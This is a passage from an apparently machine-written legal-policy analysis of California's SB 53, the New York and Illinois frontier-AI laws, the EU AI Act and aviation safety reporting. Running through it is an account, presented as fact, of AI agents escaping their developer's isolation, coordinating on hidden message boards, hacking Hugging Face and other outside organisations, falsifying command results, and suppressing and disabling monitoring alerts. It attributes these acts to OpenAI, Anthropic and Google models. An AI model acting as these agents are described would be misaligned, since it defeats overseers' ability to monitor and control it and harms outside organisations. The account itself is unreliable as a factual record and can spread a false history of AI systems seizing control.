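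The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers release their models everywhere.

A framework must describe ten things, including the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of external evaluators, its response to incidents and the risks of using its models internally. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them. Every three months, it normally sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

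The most important change is that a large developer must now keep the promises in its published safety framework. If the framework promises an account monitor and a manager switches it off, the state can fine the company. But the laws set no minimum level of safety, and a company could comply without keeping a risk register or making numerical forecasts. It can also drop a promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Since only definite promises can lead to a fine, company lawyers have a reason to replace "we will" with "we may".

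Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents and checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency rules. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

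These terms are better than those METR and Redwood Research had at OpenAI in August, when OpenAI could decide whether to give them access. But the company still chooses its auditor, and the audit mainly concerns compliance. If a company's framework commits it to a weak filter, the auditor can confirm only that the company runs that filter.

### SB 53's definition applied to the break-in

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The main reason is how much harm an incident must involve before the law requires a report.

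SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
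- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" a developer must report. The weights mentioned in the first row are the numbers a model learns in training.

| Critical safety incident | Did the break-in qualify? |
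|---|---|
| Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No. Nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No. The conduct fits, but the damage was far too small |
| A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt |
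| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit such behaviour | Probably not, but this is arguable |

The break-in was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, by agents that had escaped their developer's control, so it involved two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. A court would probably reject the argument that any harm from such conduct counts, however small, even though the rule on catastrophic risks mentions only "harm". That reading would make the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion almost meaningless.

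Deception is the only ground for a report that does not require harm. The agents got around OpenAI's isolation and communicated on hidden message boards, but getting past a barrier is not the same as deceiving the people who built it. METR and Redwood found that agents had falsified some command results, but only in small, easily spotted experiments. OpenAI would have more trouble relying on the exception for tests, because its test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. The law also gives no method for deciding when catastrophic risk has "materially increased". The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, but the text does not settle this point.

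In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. That behavior may fit the deception rule better, because the agents were apparently doing ordinary work. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders cannot find out whether OpenAI reported this to the state unless the company or the state reveals it.

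The definition also excludes near misses and most safeguard failures. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its filters would not qualify unless it had led to catastrophic harm. Even if the user in the invented company's near miss had obtained every step for growing the pathogen, the company would not have had to report it until an attack followed. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it would not cover these cases.

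A shorter deadline would not have helped either, because OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and announced this the next day, well within 72 hours. A report about the alert of 27 June would have been more useful. If the law had covered that alert, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and California's 15-day deadline on 12 July, during the attack.

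New York's law came closer to covering such events before the state amended it. According to the National Law Review, the original RAISE Act included critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a frontier model, among the safety incidents it covered. Depending on the act's other conditions, it might have covered both the June alert and the break-in.

The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the list with California's definition. Matching laws are easier for companies to follow, but New York gave up its broader definition less than four months before the break-in. The amendment also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million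 for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* records that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The attack began five days later, so the state could not draw on it when writing the law.

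### OpenAI's request to extend the law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. OpenAI was the first major AI developer to request changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also proposed stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development to prevent models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

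OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The break-in would clearly qualify. A failed attempt might also qualify, because the definition uses the word "could", and nobody would have to be hurt. But because the definition is about harm to outsiders, it would probably not cover agents that took over a service inside OpenAI, as they had by 5 July, or agents that disabled the company's monitoring, unless they also threatened another organisation's systems.

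The proposed definition matters more than the extension to models in testing. SB 53's incident rules are not limited to released models, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The rules did not cover the break-in because it caused no injury or catastrophic damage. The extension would make the most difference early in training, because a new model may not count as a "frontier model" until the developer has used more than 10²⁶ operations on it.

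The monitoring duty could also be valuable. California's 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has little to report. At present, developers take on more legal duties by improving their monitoring.

### Which employees SB 53 protects

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports, as OpenAI's old exit agreements might have done.

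The report can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. Journalists and external evaluators are not on the list, so the law would not clearly protect the conversations with METR that OpenAI allegedly punished.

The danger does not have to be illegal, which fills part of the gap in older whistleblower laws, but it does have to be catastrophic. An employee's warning about a likely cyberattack that would do $300 million in damage and injure nobody falls below the threshold. The law might also not protect the invented company's engineer, who finds the account monitor switched off. An attack that killed 10,000 people would be far above the threshold, but even without the monitor the chance of one is only 1 in 2,500 per year, and the law does not specify how likely a risk must be to count as "material".

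The engineer has a better argument if the company is a large developer and promised in its framework to use the monitor, because switching it off would then violate SB 53. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for AI companies' staff, explains that an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a statute to a government agency, a manager or a colleague who can investigate it. The engineer would therefore be protected even if their job had nothing to do with risk. A company could weaken this protection by leaving the monitor out of its framework.

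Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and on what it has done, so a one-way web form would not be enough. It must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with anyone accused in them. The law does not require an outside firm to run the channel, set a deadline for finishing the investigation or provide a right of appeal.

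SB 53 eases the burden of proof for covered employees who sue over retaliation, in the same way as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The court can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from speaking up.

Illinois has similar rules on who can report and what they can report, and adds its emergency management agency to the recipients. Its law does not include California's provisions on the burden of proof and temporary relief, but the state extended its general whistleblower law to good-faith reports of violations. New York's original act also prohibited retaliation, but the amended version does not. The state's general labour law still protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

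### The dispute over late amendments

An earlier version of SB 53 would have protected employees and contractors of large developers who reported risks or noncompliance, according to a July 2025 California State Assembly analysis. The Assembly amended the bill on 5 September, according to a California Legislature analysis, and the final law gives its special protection only to covered employees. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

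"Illusion" seems too strong, since all employees in California can still report violations. Contractors lost out, as did employees outside risk management who want to report a danger that breaks no law. These people may be the first to see a problem, for example when a contractor is hired to attack a model before its release or a network engineer notices traffic that nobody can explain.

The case for a narrow law is partly political, since a modest law that passes protects more people than an ambitious one that the governor vetoes. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener. A September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "much narrower", with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the strategy as starting with structured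 transparency and gathering evidence for later rules without freezing an economically important technology. After the break-in, however, Wiener said that Newsom should have gone with the original bill, according to Pho.

Concern about secrets is a good reason to limit who can receive a report, but a weaker reason to limit who can make one. Companies could also argue that each additional protected employee might reveal secrets under the law's protection. The list of recipients already deals with most of that risk, because a contractor who confidentially warns the attorney general does not help a competitor.

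### The first year under SB 53

No public information is available so far on how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, how many employees have used its protections, or whether the state has fined anyone under it. Incident reports and covered employees' reports are exempt from the public records law.

California's first official summaries are due from 1 January 2027, with the Office of Emergency Services reporting on incidents and the attorney general on whistleblowers. New York's first report is due in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and Illinois's is due by January 2029.

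The incident summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so they may be hard to interpret. If California reports no incidents, there may have been none that met the definition, or developers may have failed to detect or report them. A low number would be more informative if the state also published how many reports it rejected as below the threshold and what kinds of events they described.

California's best-known action against a frontier developer, its November lawsuit over the break-in, relies on older laws, under which the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and its maximum fine per violation is much higher. But to use SB 53, the attorney general would have to connect OpenAI's statements to catastrophic risk as the law defines it, or to OpenAI's compliance with its own framework.

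A fine of $1 million is also small for these companies. It is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as "large", and much less for the leading developers. Suppose a company thinks a hidden incident has a one in ten chance of being discovered. By the formula used earlier for concealment, a $1 million penalty makes reporting cheaper than hiding the incident only if reporting would cost less than about $111,000. If protected whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery to one in two, that limit rises to $1 million. Better protection for staff could therefore strengthen the reporting rule without higher fines. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the fines apply only to large ones.

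### What the Carnegie and AEI reports recommend

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. The guide starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check what the companies say.

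Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also argue that early decisions, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the state's approach for years. The report discloses that contributors to the project had moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services by the time it was published.

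The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, had compared the three state laws a month earlier. In its report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey finds that all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He considers compulsory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

Both reports thus defend making companies disclose more before telling them exactly what to do. This is reasonable if the disclosures contain the right information. The break-in is a bad sign, because the law was supposed to produce evidence about dangerous AI but did not require a report on one of the clearest examples so far. Verification is also weak in California, which does not require an outside audit. Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, may give a better idea of how much checking adds to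 disclosure.

### California's proposals of November 2026

In September 2026, amid alarm over the break-in and similar incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report came out on 18 November, two days after the state sued OpenAI. Its proposals, as summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would change SB 53 considerably:

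- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Independent organisations would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report a wider range of safety incidents.
- Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

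SB 53 lets a company write its own standards and allows the state to punish it for breaking them. These proposals would instead have the state write the minimum standards and outsiders check the company's work both before and after a release. California has already begun to prepare for this. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

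The governor's announcement does not define the wider range of incidents. If the new definition covered near misses and failed controls, OpenAI might have had to report the alert of 27 June, but if it only lowered the threshold for harm, OpenAI would still have had nothing to report until the attack on Hugging Face.

These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will largely decide whether to act on them.

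### The White House accord and the case for a mandate

The federal government has preferred voluntary promises. In late September 2026 OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that called for independent evaluators. A company that breaks a voluntary promise faces mainly embarrassment, although the FTC may be able to treat a false public promise as deceptive. California's proposals also call for outsiders to examine frontier models, but they would make testing a legal requirement. Newsom accuses President Trump of leaving regulation to the companies, and Koch and his co-authors make a similar criticism of the accord.

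The uneven record of the Seoul commitments and of companies' own frameworks supports a mandate. A mandate also helps careful companies, because a developer that spends two months on outside tests doesn't lose that time to a rival that would otherwise skip them. It would also weaken the argument in some companies' frameworks for lowering safeguards when a competitor does.

The main objection is that officials may write the wrong rules. If California had set a standard for hacking tests at the start of 2026, it might well have required developers to isolate agents from the internet but not to check whether the agents were organising among themselves. Companies would then have spent time proving that they met an incomplete standard. The state would also need staff who understand frontier models, and would have to compete for them with the companies it regulates.

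A mistaken shutdown order could also do harm, because hospitals and businesses may depend on the model. If every state wrote its own technical standards, a developer might have to run dozens of slightly different tests. The existing laws limit this problem for incident reports, since each state can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if that rule also required independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

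These objections are strongest against detailed technical standards and a cap on self-improvement, which officials would have to define before anyone knows much about it. They are weaker against wider incident reporting, because a state can require companies to report monitoring failures without knowing the best way to monitor agents. External evaluators also don't need an official standard to check whether a company's account of its tests is true. California could therefore widen its incident definition and require outside access first, then use what it learns to write the baseline standards.

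## What the European Union requires

The Hugging Face break-in fell outside California's reporting rules, but OpenAI reported it to the European Union. The EU's AI Act states the duties of frontier developers in a few lines. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a form of forecasting that the American state laws leave out.

### The Act and the Code

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models "with systemic risk". According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes a model belongs to this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add models to the class. Open-source models are not exempt from these rules, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

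Article 55 mainly requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later.

The Safety and Security chapter, one of three in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), describes how a developer can meet these duties. A developer that signs the Code can rely on it to show compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55. It could choose its own deadlines for incident reports, for example, but would have to persuade the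 Commission that they were short enough.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Seven of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks had therefore accepted that chapter. The other five (Meta, NVIDIA, G42, Magic and Naver) were not on the list, and neither were Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

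### Scenarios, tiers and the decision to proceed

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, using what it knows about incidents and near misses with its own and similar models. For each risk, it develops scenarios and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimates can be in words, such as "moderate" or "unlikely", instead of numbers.

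The chapter's list of possible sources of risk includes models' tendency to "collude" with each other. Listing a hazard helps only if the people who respond to alerts know about it. OpenAI had agreed to consider collusion well before the summer of 2026, when the leaders handling an outage did not understand why its agents' message board mattered.

Next, the signatory sets measurable risk tiers based mainly on capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It may keep developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin, but it decides for itself what counts as acceptable. Samwald and colleagues want the margin to reflect, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" and the possibility that someone deactivates a safeguard. A company that had twice underestimated its models should therefore use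 a wider margin in its third assessment.

The company has to defend that decision in a Model Report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. This report contains much of what a risk register would, though the chapter does not require a register by name. It gives the risk with and without safeguards, the limits of each safeguard, and the conditions under which the company's argument would no longer hold. The company must update the report if a relevant serious incident or near miss materially undermines that argument, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

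### Estimating when the next tier will arrive

Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties, and may draw on surveys or forecasts made with other developers.

The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the choice greatly affects how well others can check it. Suppose the invented company expects its next biology tier in "one to three years". That forecast would be correct if a model exceeded the tier at any time in a two-year period, so it shows little about the company's skill. The company could instead give a 20 per cent chance by June 2027, 60 per cent by December 2027 and 90 per cent by December 2028. If a model exceeded the tier in September 2027, the squared gaps between the forecasts and the outcomes would be 0.04, 0.16 and 0.01,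 and their average, the Brier score, would be 0.07.

Both versions comply. The chapter does not require companies to score their estimates, but the AI Office could score them itself, because signatories must give it their unredacted frameworks within five business days of approving them. It could also compare forecasts from several developers, which outsiders generally cannot do.

### Responsibility and risk culture

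Much like SaferAI's method, the chapter divides responsibility among the board, the executives who run research or products and are accountable for the risks, a separate executive who monitors the process, and internal auditors. A company that adopts this arrangement is generally presumed to comply, but it may choose a different one.

Under this arrangement, the hypothetical company's head of products would own the risk created by switching off the account monitor for large customers. A chief risk officer with no stake in a product launch would be responsible for noticing the risk.

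The rules on culture are softer. Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and Samwald and colleagues give examples of what one looks like:

- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for example by publishing it.
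- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

The last example protects warnings about dangers that break no law. But because these are only examples, a company that falls short on one does not automatically break the Code.

Signatories make firmer commitments to external evaluators. They must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for no more than 30 business days. The chapter includes no similar commitment to company staff who talk to evaluators, so it would not clearly have protected Korbak and Balesni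 at OpenAI.

### Serious incidents and their deadlines

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

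The Act requires reports "without undue delay". The Code sets specific deadlines, including one for cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
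| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

Each deadline runs from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. Deaths have a longer deadline than cyberattacks, perhaps because an attack can still be spreading while the company writes its report.

The first report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its role, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company marks what it does not yet know. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds a root-cause analysis, including which safeguards failed, and any related patterns, such as near misses. The signatories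 also agree that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may reassure company lawyers in Europe but does not bind American courts.

Here is how the deadlines would apply to an invented incident:

| Date (2027) | Event | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A customer's agent, which runs on the company's model, enters a water utility's network with stolen passwords | None yet, because the company does not know |
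| 4 March | The utility sends the company logs that point to its model | The five-day period starts |
| 9 March | The company is still investigating | First report due |
| 10 March | Engineers find that the agent has destroyed the pump controls and cut off a town's water | The two-day period starts |
| 12 March | The utility is bringing in water by lorry | Report on the disruption due |
| 6 April | The company is testing a fix | Update due, four weeks after the first report |
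| 30 April | The utility has new controls and the fix works, which resolves the incident | The 60-day period starts |
| 29 June | | Final report due |

The deadline of 12 March depends on a lenient reading that treats the intrusion and the damage as separate incidents. If they are a single incident, the two days began on 4 March, when the company learned of its model's involvement, and ended before anybody knew about the damage to the pumps. A cautious company would therefore report within two days whenever infrastructure might be at risk.

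Under the same rules, OpenAI's first report on its agents had two possible deadlines. On 20 July OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in, so the report was due by 25 July. But if the takeover of an internal service, which staff discovered on 5 July, was also a serious cybersecurity breach, a report was due by 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. The AI Office could not yet have forced OpenAI to act, and nobody knew that Hugging Face was a target, but the earlier deadline would have required OpenAI to describe the chain of events to an outsider while its hacking tests were running again.

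A signatory does not have to file a separate report for a near miss, but may have to reassess its framework if the near miss suggests that the risks are unacceptable. The alert of 27 June therefore matters somewhat more in the EU than in California.

### The whistleblower tool and directive

Employees can report to the AI Office themselves through the whistleblower tool it opened in November 2025. They can send information anonymously and then answer follow-up questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists the tool alongside a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models.

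Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the protections of the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Before then, they could rely on the directive only if their report also concerned a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety.

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who reasonably believe what they report. They can go straight to an authority, or to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger to the public is imminent. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel that acknowledges reports within seven days and gives feedback within three months. If a company punishes someone who made a report, it has to prove that the report was not the reason.

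Like most American whistleblower laws, the directive protects reports of breaches, not reports of dangers in general. But in the EU, the AI Act makes it a breach to fail to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The engineer who finds the account monitor switched off could therefore argue that the company has stopped reducing a biological risk, even if its framework doesn't mention the monitor.

The larger problem is that each member state writes the directive into its own law, which mainly helps people who work in Europe. A researcher in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office but would probably have to rely on American law to challenge a dismissal. The AI Office could still count the dismissal against a signatory, because the Code's example about retaliation covers "any person".

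### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million. If such a company thought a hidden incident had a one in ten chance of discovery, the threat of that fine would make reporting the incident cheaper than hiding it, provided that reporting cost less than about €67 million. With California's $1 million fine, that threshold is about $111,000.

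The Digital Omnibus, a late package of amendments to the Act, postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change the start date for enforcement against general-purpose models. The amendments had already changed the Act by 27 July, the date of the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*.

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The questions covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

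OpenAI reported some incidents but not others. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had sent no formal report about a May episode involving RubyGems, a public software library, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers had revealed the episode and alleged that OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. The company also had not reported that agents had turned a German-language website into a message board.

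It is unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. Euractiv notes that the Act does not say exactly how serious an incident must be to require a report, and infers that the company may be reading the duty narrowly. Experts disagree even about whether the break-in had to be reported. Hennis (2026) doubts that it did in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act did require a report, but that it may not cover future incidents.

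The Commission's tone hardened as more cases emerged. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A week later Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also hacked outside organisations. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). No fine or recall appears to have followed.

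The investigation may depend on whether the Act covers models still in testing. Constantin reports that lawyers point to its exemption for research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar quoted by Soares, calls the Act "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market. The Commission replies that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although that phrase was hardly meant for a laboratory test that accidentally affects the real world. The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since a duty to prevent loss of control would be of little use if it started only at release, but the Act's wording supports that reading less clearly.

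Outsiders know even less about the Model Reports. Signatories publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the AI Office may be the only body able to compare developers' promises with the reports they sent.

### Burden and paperwork

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The chapter does require a lot of documentation. A signatory must justify its risk tiers, describe its tests and safeguards, explain its choice of evaluators, record every change, and keep some documents for ten years. Terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art" also make it unclear when a signatory has done enough.

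The European Commission replies that signing reduces the administrative burden, because a company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance from scratch. The chapter applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models. They can cover several models in one report, and smaller firms can give less detail. The large developers already produce frameworks and risk assessments, so the extra work is probably modest for them. The complaint about uncertainty is fairer, and OpenAI's incident reports suggest that uncertainty can also benefit a company.

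A more serious worry is that a company could write an excellent Model Report and still miss what its agents are doing. Some requirements reduce this risk. For example, companies must include at least five random samples from each relevant test so that the AI Office can judge the results itself. But if one transcript in 100 showed agents using a hidden message board, five samples would include such a transcript only about 5 per cent of the time. The office can ask for more, and 300 samples would raise the chance to about 95 per cent, but someone would have to read them to find it.

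The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the office has the legal powers but needs more resources, expertise and political backing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute calls the requests for information a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company threatened with a recall can switch to another model. He suggests that regulators specify which fixes they could demand, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer solves the problem.

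## How aviation, nuclear power and finance use the same practices

The EU's AI Office, which receives incident reports from AI developers, can also help to get those developers fined. American aviation has separated reporting from enforcement since 1976, when NASA began collecting safety reports in place of the regulator. Nuclear plant operators inspect each other, and in finance the SEC pays people who report fraud.

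### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later the crew of TWA flight 514 made the same mistake, and their plane hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The FAA set up a national reporting programme the following spring. It soon recognised that pilots would not trust a programme run by the agency that punishes them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from a pilots' association. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to receive the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe how the system works:

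1. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, drone operators or anybody else can report an unsafe event or a hazard, online or by post.
2. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They refer crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. The FAA gets both kinds, with the names still attached.
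3. If a hazard is urgent, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an Alert Bulletin to whoever can fix it. Less urgent hazards go out in a "For Your Information" notice.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter to ask for details.
5. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything that could identify other people in the report.
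6. Analysts combine reports of the same event, add the most useful ones to a public database and destroy the originals.

The reporter also gets limited immunity. The FAA can't use the report itself as evidence, except for crimes and accidents. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent
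- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days

A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude therefore has a reason to report it even if nobody seems to have noticed. In 2021 the FAA said that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. Recipients often act on its alerts, though NASA cannot order them to. After one notice, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" that marks a closed area and move it closer to the runway.

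NASA called the 2023 increase in reports a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but the count alone can't show it, because the number of reports also depends on how much people fly. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, which NASA (2021) attributes to the drop in flying during the pandemic. Handling so many reports also takes money. In an older InvestigateWest article, the ASRS director at the time said that funding had been flat since 1997, and staff fully processed only about a fifth of the reports.

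In October 2026 the FAA extended this kind of protection to safety information that companies volunteer through a government-industry partnership. It exempted the information from most public records requests (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The exemption does not cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct.

### Mandatory safety management and the Reagan National collision

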